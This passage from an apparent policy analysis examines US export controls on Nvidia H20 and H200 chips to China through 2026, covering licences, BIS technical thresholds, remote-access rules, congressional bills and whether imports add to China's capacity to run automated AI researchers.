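The United States kept granting licences anyway. Quartz (2026) reported in mid-May that the approved buyers included Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and JD.com, and that the distributors Lenovo and Foxconn could sell to Chinese customers. Reuters counted about ten approved companies, each limited to 75,000 chips. Lenovo confirmed that it had approval. Nvidia had still not delivered any chips when Huang travelled to Beijing that week for Trump's summit with Xi.

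These limits are hard to reconcile with the approvals that the House Foreign Affairs Committee later published. The committee's total of 879,000 chips included 150,000 for Tencent, twice the reported limit. Tencent may have had more than one licence, since the figures include AMD's chips as well as Nvidia's, or the government may have raised the limit. Either way, the number of licences would not have held China back. Approvals in the first six months came close to the roughly one million chips that the volume limit might allow.

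Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary of commerce who runs BIS, gave the first official account of deliveries at a hearing of the same committee on 14 July. "There have been minimal exports of any H200s to China so far," he said, according to *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (AsiaOne, 2026). *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that he also called the quantity "trivial" and that his statement covered Hong Kong as well as the mainland. *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reported the same week that the group of licensed buyers was still growing.

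Kessler defended the policy by arguing that little had happened under it. This addresses concerns about how many chips are in China now, but not concerns about the policy itself, because Beijing had kept that number low and could change its mind.

It partly did so within weeks. ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 H200s during the summer, the Financial Times reported in August, and other Chinese companies expected similar amounts. The Next Web's *Nvidia’s H200 finally reaches Chinese buyers, though maybe not mainland China* adds that Beijing wanted the companies to keep the hardware in Hong Kong. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that China had begun to consider import licences one at a time, much as the United States did with export licences. Each company could apparently buy up to 100,000 chips under its American licence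 but had to keep most of them outside the mainland.

US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so sending a chip there requires an export licence. The border still matters to the Chinese government, since keeping the chips in Hong Kong lets Chinese companies use them while protecting the mainland market for Huawei and other domestic suppliers. A company can run agents in Hong Kong for researchers in Beijing or Shenzhen, since only text has to cross the border.

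In August, Nvidia forecast revenue of about $108 billion for the next quarter and assumed that none of it would come from data-centre computing sales to China. But it sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products there in the quarter that ended on 25 October. In early November, Reuters reported that around 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports.

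The published figures count different things:

| Number of chips | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 879,000 | Nvidia and AMD chips that the Commerce Department approved for Chinese companies, December 2025 to May 2026 |
| 600,000 | H200s in storage in Hong Kong in November 2026, according to Reuters |
| About 96,000 | H200s that Nvidia's $2.4 billion of sales would represent at $25,000 each |
| About 10,000 each | H200s that several large Chinese internet companies have received |

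The last two figures agree quite well. If each of the ten or so approved companies received 10,000 chips, the total would be about 100,000. The 600,000 is much harder to explain. At $25,000 each, those chips would be worth $15 billion, over six times what Nvidia reported for the quarter, and Kessler's testimony rules out large shipments before the middle of July. Nvidia might still own the chips, in which case it would not have recorded a sale, or the number might be too high. It would be unwise to assume that Chinese companies own all 600,000 chips, and even riskier to assume that the chips are running.

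### The reports of November 2026

Two investigations in November examined how the Commerce Department had granted the licences. In the first, The New York Times found that the department had cleared a Beijing company called New Matrix to assemble H200 servers. New Matrix had an empty office and ties to Wise Road, a company on an American blacklist, according to Times of AI's *NYT* (2026). The newspaper also investigated a second buyer, and Tom's Hardware's *Two Chinese companies cleared to buy banned Nvidia AI chips* describes both companies as linked to sanctioned suppliers of China's military. If that is right, the condition against military use was not working as intended, because the government can't rely on a buyer's promise when it doesn't know who the buyer is.

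The second came from The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, in which three people with knowledge of the matter said that Kessler had pressured staff to approve H200 sales faster. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official*, notes that some of the approvals went ahead over the objections of other agencies. This makes Kessler's July testimony to Congress less reassuring, since the official who described the exports as trivial was reportedly trying to speed up the approvals. It does not contradict the testimony, which was about shipments.

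Both reports were about military links and improper procedure. The public accounts of them do not suggest that anyone in the government objected to the licences because the chips could run automated AI researchers.

Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in the second week of November, while facing allegations about a relationship with a suspected Chinese spy, and Nvidia's China business came under heavier scrutiny, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. A few days later, the Commerce Department released a rule that Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls the first policy response to the scandal.

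That rule dealt with remote access, which had let Chinese companies rent advanced American chips in other countries' data centres without importing anything. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that it wanted to stop companies from using such arrangements to get around the limits on physical shipments. Its announcement referred to advanced "super intelligence" chips but did not discuss automated research. The Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS," a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*.

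The rule took effect on 19 November. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence to supply a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide Chinese-owned companies with more computing power than roughly 760 H200s. Data centres that already provide more than this have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also added licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies.

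This affects where Chinese companies can put chips that Beijing will not let into the mainland. A large cluster in Malaysia, for example, would now need American permission even if a local company owned it. Hong Kong seems to be the main place left that both governments would accept, if the buyer has an American licence.

Rented chips may also matter much more than licensed ones. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the rule could cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion in data-centre revenue next year, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Licensed Hopper sales, at $2.4 billion a quarter, come to less than $10 billion a year.

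On 17 November, two days before the rule took effect, Nvidia said it was no longer shipping licensed Hopper chips to China. Kress, then interim chief executive, gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. Nvidia also announced a board committee on national security and export controls that day. Its new chair, Harvey Jones, said that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

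Technopolis News presents the halt as Nvidia's decision to avoid a political risk. Beijing's behaviour could explain it just as well, since Nvidia has little reason to send more chips while hundreds of thousands are waiting in Hong Kong. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, told the outlet that Beijing would rather build demand for its own chips than keep relying on better ones from Nvidia. The US government did not order the halt, as far as anyone has reported, and it still considers H200 applications case by case.

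### Bills in Congress

Members of Congress from both parties have tried to take some of these decisions away from the president. In 2025 the Senate added the GAIN AI Act to its version of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence bill. The act would have made chip companies serve American customers before Chinese ones. The New York Times (2025) reported in September that Nvidia was campaigning against such limits. Congressional leaders left the measure out of the final bill in December, at almost the same time that Trump announced the H200 decision.

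The H200 decision led to a stronger proposal, the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would let Congress review and block sales of advanced AI chips to China, roughly as it already can with weapons sales. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by a large majority in January 2026. In July, Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, got it into the Senate's draft of the next defence bill, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026).

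Two other measures accompanied it. The Chip Security Act aims to stop smuggling by verifying where exported chips are, and the MATCH Act concerns chipmaking equipment, some of which comes from allies such as the Netherlands. Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, reports that China's government condemned the package as a threat to global supply chains.

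*Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence bill by mid-October. Senate Democrats Charles Schumer, Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim had meanwhile kept up the pressure on Trump with a news conference about his meeting with Xi in September. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) describes the news conference as part of a wider argument over chip controls.

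Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, was the last obstacle inside Congress until he agreed on 3 December to add three chip-export bills to the defence bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the AI OVERWATCH Act would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Leaders expected to release the full text within days. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than 50 years, so the measures have a good chance of becoming law, but as of 5 December neither chamber had voted on the final version.

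Even if the ban passes, it will not reverse the decision on the H200. Companies could still apply to sell the chip, and BIS could still approve the sales. BIS already refuses to let Nvidia sell Blackwell chips directly to China, so the ban would mainly stop the president from changing that policy, as Trump considered doing with the B30A.

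## Whether rules built around training miss inference

Somala's fourth premise is that the United States built its chip controls around training and so let through chips that are good at inference. This fairly describes the limits in force when Nvidia designed the H20, but it does not fit the H200.

### Processing speed and links, 2022 and 2023

BIS issued its first controls on AI chips in October 2022 and based them on two measures. One was processing speed, which the rules now call total processing performance (TPP):

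TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of the numbers

The H20 does 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 296 × 8 = 2,368. If a chip supports several bit lengths, the highest TPP counts.

The other measure was the speed of the chip's links to other chips. A chip needed a licence for China if it had a TPP of at least 4,800 and links of at least 600 GB per second. According to ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022), BIS counted data moving to and from other chips "other than volatile memories". HBM is volatile memory, so BIS expressly excluded the memory bandwidth that limits how fast a model generates text.

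Because a chip had to reach both limits, Nvidia could avoid the rule by reducing either measure. The H800 kept the H100's processor but cut the link speed from 900 GB per second to 400. The National Law Review explains that BIS closed this route in October 2023 by dropping link speed as a test. BIS also added a measure called performance density, which is TPP divided by the processor's area in square millimetres. Covington's *US Expands October 7, 2022 Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing* (2023) describes this as a guard against workarounds. Without it, a company could split one powerful processor into several small ones, each below the TPP limit, and leave the buyer to connect them.

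Under the new rule, which the law firm Wiley sets out in *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition of Semiconductor Equipment*, BIS controlled a data-centre chip if it met any one of these conditions:

- TPP of 4,800 or more
- TPP of 1,600 or more, and performance density of 5.92 or more
- TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800, and performance density from 1.6 up to 5.92
- TPP of 1,600 or more, and performance density from 3.2 up to 5.92

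The H20 meets none of them. Its TPP is 32 points below 2,400, and its processor measures about 814 square millimetres, so its performance density is 2.9. If Nvidia had made it 1.4 percent faster, the third condition would have applied. BIS's conditions did not cover the chip's memory bandwidth, which is 4 TB per second. Because the limit on link speed was gone, Nvidia could also give the H20 the full 900 GB per second, more than twice what the H800 had.

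The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) was fairly open about its focus on training. It said it had widened the rule to catch chips "still useful for training advanced AI with military applications", as Export Compliance Daily reported. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), it also asked the public how to narrow the limits to chips that raised concerns about training large AI systems.

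In the same document, BIS asked for comments on a possible exemption that would let a company sell restricted chips in sealed sets of, for example, up to 256, if each set could exchange no more than 1 GB per second with the outside world in at least one direction. The limit was meant to prevent buyers from joining many sets to train a large model. But in the idealised calculation for long texts, 256 H100s could run about 3,500 copies of a model and write some 147,000 tokens per second, or less than 1 MB of text. The limit would therefore have allowed such a set more than a thousand times the bandwidth it needed to run research agents.

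BIS gave broader reasons for having controls at all. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) lists military decision-making, autonomous weapons systems and surveillance, most of which involve running finished models. The 2023 document mentions China's "development and deployment" of AI models. So officials worried about how China would use AI, but they seem to have assumed that limiting the chips for training would be enough to prevent those uses.

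That assumption was more reasonable in October 2023 than a year or two later, when models began to reason at length and inference became part of training them. But SemiAnalysis described the H20's advantage within weeks of the 2023 rule, and BIS left the gap open for about 17 months, by the end of which it is hard to call the gap an oversight.

### Memory in December 2024 and April 2025

In December 2024, BIS also restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to China. Welch and Schneider (2024), in *Biden's Final Export Control Salvo*, raised the possibility that Chinese stockpiling had already made parts of the new controls obsolete. IFP says that the plan had leaked nearly six months earlier and that Huawei used the time to buy a year's supply.

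The restriction applied to HBM sold separately, which Chinese companies need to build their own AI chips, so BIS was trying to slow Huawei's production. The restriction did not cover chips with HBM already attached. Chinese companies reportedly had about 1.3 million H20s on order in the spring of 2025, and those chips would have contained around 125 million GB of HBM, as much as nearly a million of Huawei's Ascend 910Cs. Buyers cannot move the memory to a Chinese chip, but for inference they would have no reason to, since the H20 makes good use of it.

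The government's letter of April 2025 finally dealt with this. In the words of Nvidia (2025), it covered any chip "achieving the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, or combination thereof". Intel gave its Chinese customers more exact figures, which appear in The Sun Malaysia's *Intel will need license to export AI chips to Chinese clients*. A chip needed a licence if it reached any one of three limits:

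- 1,400 GB per second of memory bandwidth
- 1,100 GB per second of input and output bandwidth
- 1,700 GB per second for the two together

The H20 has almost three times the permitted memory bandwidth, so it needed a licence on that ground alone.

The two companies' descriptions differ slightly. A chip with 2,000 GB per second of memory bandwidth could be exported freely to China under Nvidia's description, but not under Intel's. Nvidia probably designed its next chip for China, the RTX Pro 6000D, to stay within the lower limit. In August 2025 Reuters reported that the chip had a memory bandwidth of 1,398 GB per second.

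The letter blocked H20 exports to China for about four months, until the government began granting licences in August 2025. The licence requirement stayed in place. In August 2026, Nvidia (2026) still listed memory bandwidth among the measures that determine what it can sell to China, along with TPP, performance density and link speed. The rules therefore covered inference chips after April 2025, and the H20 became exportable again because officials chose to approve it.

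### The ceilings of January 2026

The earlier rules set a level above which a chip needs a licence. The January 2026 rule sets ceilings below which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) will consider an application on its merits. To qualify, a chip must have a total processing performance (TPP) of less than 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth of less than 6,500 GB per second, counting both high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and ordinary graphics memory.

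The text of the rule requires a chip to stay within both ceilings, but McGuire, in *The New AI Chip Export Policy to China*, summarises them with an "or" between them. If "or" were correct, a chip with a modest processor could have unlimited memory bandwidth and still qualify, which would recreate the H20 gap on a larger scale.

The table shows how each set of limits would treat each of the three chips, including chips that came out after those limits.

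| Test | H20 | H200 | B300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPP | 2,368 | 15,832 | at least 40,000 |
| Performance density | 2.9 | 19 | over 20 |
| Memory bandwidth (GB per second) | 4,000 | 4,800 | 8,000 |
| October 2022: TPP of at least 4,800 and links of at least 600 GB per second | Not restricted | Restricted | Restricted |
| October 2023: TPP of at least 4,800, or a lower TPP with enough density | Not restricted | Restricted | Restricted |
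| December 2024: HBM sold separately | Not restricted | Not restricted | Not restricted |
| April 2025: memory of at least 1,400, links of at least 1,100, or 1,700 together | Restricted | Restricted | Restricted |
| January 2026: TPP below 21,000 and memory below 6,500 | Below both ceilings | Below both ceilings | Above both ceilings |

The H200's TPP and performance density are each more than three times the October 2023 limits, so BIS would have had to refuse it under any version of the old policy. Kessler defended the decision to relax license review as a way to strengthen American technology, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. Even if that decision was a mistake, better technical limits would not have prevented it.

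BIS appears to have set the ceilings to fit existing products. The rule names the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples, and Pillsbury describes the matching tariff as applying to two narrow bands of TPP. The upper band starts at 20,800. If the MI325X is in that band, as CNAS's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026) indicates, its TPP is within 1 percent of the ceiling.

IAPS's *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s* treats both ceilings as proxies for training ability. That may have been the intention, since training needs memory bandwidth too, but the ceilings restrict inference less. A chip just below them would have about 80 percent of the memory bandwidth of the B300, one of the best American chips of early 2026, and at most about half of its TPP. It could run agents nearly as fast as the B300 on long texts, where bandwidth limits speed.

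Nvidia can't easily design such a chip for China, though. BIS limited the policy to chips that were already on sale in the United States when it published the rule. The volume limit would also allow no exports of a chip with no American customers.

The conditions on buyers cover inference but do little to limit it. A buyer that rents out the chips must control who uses them for training and inference, and may not give military users remote access for any purpose. Exporters must list remote users from China and seven other countries, and describe the buyer's checks on customers and its physical security. The buyer must also promise not to pass on "model weights trained on the AI commodities" to undisclosed users. This promise would not cover an open model that a laboratory downloads and runs on H200s, because the laboratory did not train it on those chips.

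### The limit on supercomputers

One older rule did apply to the H20 before April 2025. Since October 2022, exporters have needed a licence to supply even fairly ordinary chips if they know or have reason to believe the chips are for a supercomputer in China. BIS defines a supercomputer as a computing system that fits within 41,600 cubic feet (about 1,200 cubic metres) and can do at least 100 petaflops with 64-bit numbers or 200 petaflops with 32-bit numbers. A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second.

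IFP argued in April 2025 that large H20 orders probably breached this rule. By its figures, each H20 performs 74 trillion 32-bit operations per second, so about 2,700 of them reach the 200-petaflop limit. A cluster of that size would occupy roughly 15,300 cubic feet, including aisles, which is well within the rule's volume limit. To use 1.3 million H20s without building a supercomputer, the buyers would need almost 500 separate clusters. IFP thought this very unlikely because companies seldom build many small clusters when they can build a large one.

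The 74 trillion figure is for TF32, a format that rounds 32-bit numbers to speed up the arithmetic. With ordinary 32-bit numbers, the H20 reaches 44 trillion, which would raise the limit to about 4,500 chips and reduce the number of clusters to about 290. That is still a lot of clusters, so IFP's conclusion holds in either format.

IFP also had evidence about one buyer, Tencent, which mentioned H20s in the published code for its model Hunyuan-Large. Training this model on fewer than 2,700 H20s would have taken four to nine months. DeepSeek trained a model of about the same size in under two months, so IFP inferred that Tencent had used a bigger cluster. This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, because Tencent has not said how long the training took, and the instructions that mention H20s cover only fine-tuning, a much smaller job that adjusts a model after its main training.

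The argument about order size is also weaker if the buyers wanted H20s for inference, as IFP feared. Companies prefer large clusters mainly because training a large model requires many chips to work closely together, so buyers who wanted the chips for inference had less reason to concentrate them. They might still have done so to save on buildings and staff, but it is unclear whether a hall full of servers that each run their own copies of a model counts as one "system". BIS wasn't sure how far its definition reached, and in 2023 it asked for comments on whether ordinary commercial data centres would increasingly fall under it.

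When the April letter cited the supercomputer risk, IFP added a note to its report saying that the government had found H20 exports to violate the rule. Nvidia's filing, however, mentions only a risk.

Even strict enforcement would do little to limit the number of automated researchers. A cluster of 2,700 H20s could hold about 45,000 copies of the model in the earlier calculation. At the middle estimate of seven workers per chip, it would support about 19,000 workers, and a company could build another cluster across town. Because the agents exchange text and code, which ordinary internet connections can carry, five hundred small clusters would run about as many agents as one large cluster with the same total number of chips.

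The limit would hinder the agents' experiments more. A laboratory couldn't quickly test an idea on a very large model with a cluster limited to 2,700 H20s. Smaller tests would be unaffected. METR's agents used 32 H100s for their work on the NanoGPT speedrun, equal in processing speed to about 210 H20s. A limit on cluster size slows research to the extent that ideas need testing at full scale, and it may push laboratories to get better at learning from small experiments.

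### A permanent limit on memory bandwidth

IFP's main proposal in April 2025 was to add memory bandwidth to the published export rules, alongside TPP and performance density. This is the most direct answer to Somala's premise. A published limit would also be clearer than private letters, whose contents the public learned from Nvidia's investor filings and Intel's messages to customers.

Chip designers respond to any limit by stopping just short of it. The H800 had links below 600 GB per second, the H20 had a TPP 1.3 percent below 2,400, and the RTX Pro 6000D had memory bandwidth 0.1 percent below 1,400 GB per second. A rule can still work when this happens. At 1,400 GB per second, a chip that spends its time reading from memory would generate about a third as many tokens as an H20. To match the H20's output, a buyer would need about three times as many chips, plus the servers and electricity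 to run them. The rule failed with the H20 because Nvidia gave up processing performance, which mattered little for generating long texts, and kept memory bandwidth, which mattered most.

A limit on bandwidth alone would leave a similar loophole, because throughput also depends on memory size. For a mixture-of-experts model with 500 GB of parameters and 5 GB of cache per copy, an eight-chip H20 server has room for 53 copies and generates about 2,200 tokens per second. With twice the memory and the same bandwidth, it would have room for 207 copies and generate about 4,300 tokens per second. Under the January 2026 rule, exporters must report the size of the memory packaged with a chip, and a laboratory must confirm it, but BIS has not limited that size.

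### Restricting any chip that contains HBM

IFP proposed instead to restrict any data-centre AI chip that comes with the kind of HBM that BIS already restricts when sold separately. This rule would have covered the H20 from the start. BIS could reuse its existing definitions, and Nvidia could not get around the rule by slowing down the processor.

IFP itself thinks BIS could not adjust this rule as easily as a bandwidth limit when technology changes. The rule would treat a chip with a little HBM the same as one with a lot, and it would miss fast chips that use other kinds of memory. The RTX Pro 6000D uses graphics memory, so the rule would not have covered it even if Nvidia had doubled its bandwidth.

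### Caps on total quantity

If agents can run on small groups of chips anywhere, the total number of chips matters more than the size of any one site. The cap in the January 2026 rule comes closest to limiting that total. It counts everything shipped since a product first went on sale. If 85 percent of the two million H200s sold went to American customers, as CNAS assumed, China's allowance is 850,000. Including the MI325X raises the allowance to the equivalent of nearly 900,000 H200s. CNAS expected it to grow little because American buyers have mostly moved to newer chips. The 879,000 chips approved by the end of May 2026 would nearly use it up.

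But the cap applies to each product separately. McGuire says it might also allow a million H100s, and CNAS estimates that the total could reach the equivalent of 2.3 million H200s if the government approved every chip that now qualifies. McGuire worries more about the precedent, because applying the same formula to the GB300, a Blackwell product, could allow sales of 2.5 million to China in 2027. CNAS adds that the administration can change the rule whenever it likes.

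The unit used for the cap matters too. In the introduction to the rule, BIS describes the cap as half the number of units shipped, but the binding text uses total TPP. The two measures are equivalent for a single product, but TPP would be a poor choice for a cap on all AI chips together. One H200 has the TPP of 6.7 H20s, and in the earlier calculation for long texts, those 6.7 H20s would generate more than five times as many tokens as one H200. A country with an allowance in TPP could therefore get far more automated researchers by using it for chips like the H20. A cap meant to limit inference would need to count memory bandwidth as well.

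### Location checks

Limits on sales work only if chips stay where the seller sent them. The Chip Security Act is meant to keep them there. It was already moving through Congress in April, according to Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026).

IFP favours locating chips by measuring delay. A trusted server sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server times the exchange. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds must come from a chip less than 1,500 kilometres away. A smuggler can delay the reply to make a chip seem farther away but cannot make it seem closer. IFP says this needs no new hardware and cites an estimate that the system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. The owner could take a chip offline, but doing so often would give BIS a reason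 to investigate.

Location checks would help against smuggling and diversion through third countries. They would do little about a licensed H200 in Hong Kong or Shenzhen, because the chip is where its licence allows it to be. Country-level checks can't show who is using the chip or what it is running. CNAS, which supports location checks as a partial remedy, thinks it is virtually impossible to stop banned users from accessing chips in China remotely. Beijing's objections to tracking are a further problem for Nvidia, but less of one for an American official who wants fewer chips to reach China.

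### Ordinary commercial use

All of these remedies would also restrict ordinary uses of AI, a problem the old limits had to a lesser degree. Training a leading model takes a large cluster, and few companies do it, so officials could try to restrict it without affecting everyone who uses AI. But every chatbot, translation service and coding assistant uses inference. The chip reads parameters and caches from memory in the same way whether the model is planning an experiment or answering a customer's complaint, so no limit on memory bandwidth can restrict the first use without restricting the second.

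Critics of export controls object to that breadth. ITIF's *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership* (2025) accepts that the United States should keep advanced AI technology from China's military, but argues that cutting American companies off from the whole Chinese market does more harm than good. It calls years of patching loopholes "almost comical". Nvidia says in its August 2026 filing that its exclusion from China's data-centre market has helped competitors build up their own customer and developer bases.

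BIS already exempts some chips that are not meant for data centres, as long as their TPP is below 4,800, and it could do the same under a bandwidth rule. This would protect people who buy graphics cards for games, but not a Chinese hospital or online shop that wants to run a language model on data-centre chips. People who believe that automated researchers will soon decide which country leads in AI may accept restricting so much ordinary business, but those who expect only modest gains from them have much less reason to.

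## Whether sales add to China's capacity to run researchers

Somala's fifth premise is that chips sold to China add to its capacity for inference. A chip from Nvidia clearly adds to the data centre that installs it. It adds less to the country's total if the sale leads Chinese companies to make fewer chips of their own, which is what many supporters of the sales expect:

Added capacity = capacity of imported chips − capacity of domestic chips that China no longer makes

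The sale adds nothing to China's computing capacity if imports displace an equal amount of domestic production. If Chinese factories can sell everything they make regardless of Nvidia's sales, all of the imported capacity is extra.

### The case for selling

Nvidia and the Trump administration have mostly argued that sales weaken Huawei and keep Chinese developers on American technology. *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong*, from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, argues that the sales take money from Nvidia's Chinese competitors, pay for research into the next American chips, and keep leading Chinese AI companies reliant on American products.

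The first point is that when Nvidia cannot sell in China, Huawei has the market largely to itself and Chinese engineers have a stronger reason to develop replacements for Nvidia's chips. ITIF points out that Beijing discouraged H20 purchases after Washington allowed them again, and concludes that the American ban had been doing what Beijing wanted.

The point about reliance mainly concerns software. Developers program Nvidia's chips using its CUDA platform, which has many tools built around it. Huawei has its own platform, CANN. Switching between them is slow and expensive, so a developer who has moved to CANN may never return to CUDA.

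The claim about research funding is harder to support with the sales so far. Nvidia's licensed sales to China in the quarter to October were $2.4 billion, about 2 percent of the $108 billion in revenue it had forecast for that quarter. Selling 900,000 H200s at $25,000 each would bring in $22.5 billion, but Nvidia can evidently pay for its research without it. ITIF, which supports the sales as a source of research funding, objects to the government's 25 percent charge on them because it takes money that Nvidia could spend on new chips.

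ITIF also argues that China does not need the H200. It says that China has about a quarter of the world's data-centre capacity, compared with 44 percent for the United States, and had a surplus after a rush of construction. It also says that electricity is a bigger bottleneck than chips, and that China is better placed to supply it. If this were right, extra H200s would make little difference to the number of researchers China could run. But a country can have spare data-centre capacity and still lack good AI chips, and ITIF says in the same piece that Chinese companies have strong demand for the H200. Companies with plenty of suitable chips would have little reason to want more, so much of the surplus was probably hardware they did not want to use for leading models.

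### What limits Huawei's output

IFP and McGuire reply that Chinese production is limited by factory capacity, not by a lack of customers. In McGuire's middle case, Huawei makes one million AI chips in 2026, with less than 3 percent of the computing power of Nvidia's output. Doubling the number of chips raises the share only to about 4 percent. IFP puts China's total output at 1 to 2 percent of American production in 2026. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia, even with stockpiled and smuggled foreign memory. McGuire and IFP both draw on SemiAnalysis, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Still, the estimates would have to be several times too low for Huawei to be able to replace large American shipments.

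Analysts differ somewhat on which part of chip production holds China back. McGuire emphasises that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, cannot get the equipment to make more advanced processors. Tom's Hardware reports that SMIC gets fewer working processors from each wafer than TSMC, and takes about eight months to turn a wafer into a packaged Ascend chip, compared with three at TSMC for similar technology. But SemiAnalysis calculates that SMIC could make tens of millions of Ascend processors a year if it used all its advanced capacity for them. Epoch AI identifies high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as the tightest limit. It thinks that with only Chinese-made HBM, Huawei's output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

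A shortage of HBM is especially harmful to running agents, because memory determines how many copies of an agent fit on a chip and how fast they can generate text. The roughly 900,000 H200s that the January 2026 rule might allow would contain about 127 million GB of HBM. That is about as much as in a million Ascend 910Cs, Huawei's output for the whole year in McGuire's middle case. Declining the H200s would not enable China to make that memory itself.

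The argument for substitution is stronger over a longer period. Sales today could reduce Huawei's profits and give its engineers less practice, which would lower its output several years from now. IFP doubts this because Beijing can guarantee customers for Huawei by requiring state bodies and critical industries to buy Chinese chips. IFP also thinks Chinese developers will help improve Huawei's software whatever the United States does. Beijing had already made DeepSeek use Huawei's chips, and DeepSeek failed to complete a training run as a result, even though it owned Nvidia chips that could have completed it.

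Epoch AI expects Chinese memory production to catch up gradually by 2030, after which the weaker performance of Huawei's chips would become the main problem. Once Huawei can make as many chips as its customers want, each Nvidia sale is more likely to replace a Huawei sale. The case that imports add to China's total computing power is therefore much stronger for 2026 to 2028 than for the 2030s.

### The Chinese market in 2026

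Prices give the clearest test of the two positions. Huawei raised the price of the Ascend 950DT by 60 percent and told customers that components were scarce, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). If American chips were pushing out Chinese ones, Huawei would have chips it could not sell. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) reports that sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for an eight-chip H200 server by the end of October, about three times the price a year earlier. That is around $110,000 per chip, including the rest of the server, while Nvidia charges about $25,000 for the chip alone.

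These prices would be unlikely if China had a surplus of computing power. They strongly suggest that another H200 arriving there in late 2026 would have added to the country's total. But Beijing caused part of the shortage itself, because it had not approved the large-scale import of the roughly 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong.

Chinese technology companies want the chips now, but the government worries more about depending on them. In July, The Information reported a compromise, summarised by AsiaOne. Officials told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could get permission to buy limited numbers of H200s for training, probably fewer than 200,000 in total. For inference, Beijing wanted the companies to use Chinese processors first.

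Leading Chinese laboratories already divide their work in roughly this way. The Straits Times reports that DeepSeek and others still mostly train on Nvidia chips but run more of their finished models on Chinese ones. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in Inner Mongolia to run its models. At 4 TB per second each, they would together have as much memory bandwidth as 133,000 H200s. Nvidia's $2.4 billion of licensed sales would amount to about 96,000 H200s.

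This weakens the idea that the H200s are going to China mainly to run researchers, but they could still help with that. A company that starts training on H200s can move its older Nvidia chips to running agents. The agents also need chips to test their ideas on, and H200s are much better for that than H20s. DeepSeek's arrangement also weakens ITIF's point about software. It suggests that CUDA is harder to replace for training than for inference, so selling H200s might not stop Chinese companies from moving their agents to Huawei chips.

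McGuire and IFP were right about the shortage but misjudged how Beijing would respond to it. Just after Trump allowed H200 sales in December 2025, McGuire wrote that China's refusal of the H20 had almost certainly been a tactic to get better chips. But Beijing then held back most of the H200s too. IFP expected Chinese companies to buy the H200 in large numbers because China had no rival product and had not restricted it, but Chinese officials soon did. Beijing seems willing to accept a worse shortage now to build a larger chip industry later.

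### Chips that need no licence

Chinese companies have also turned to the RTX PRO 5500, a weaker Nvidia workstation chip that complies with US export limits. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than three million at about $11,400 each, and total Chinese orders exceeded six million, according to *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026), a Reuters article published by BNN Bloomberg. One of Reuters' sources said Nvidia had told partners they might get only 5 to 10 percent of what they asked for.

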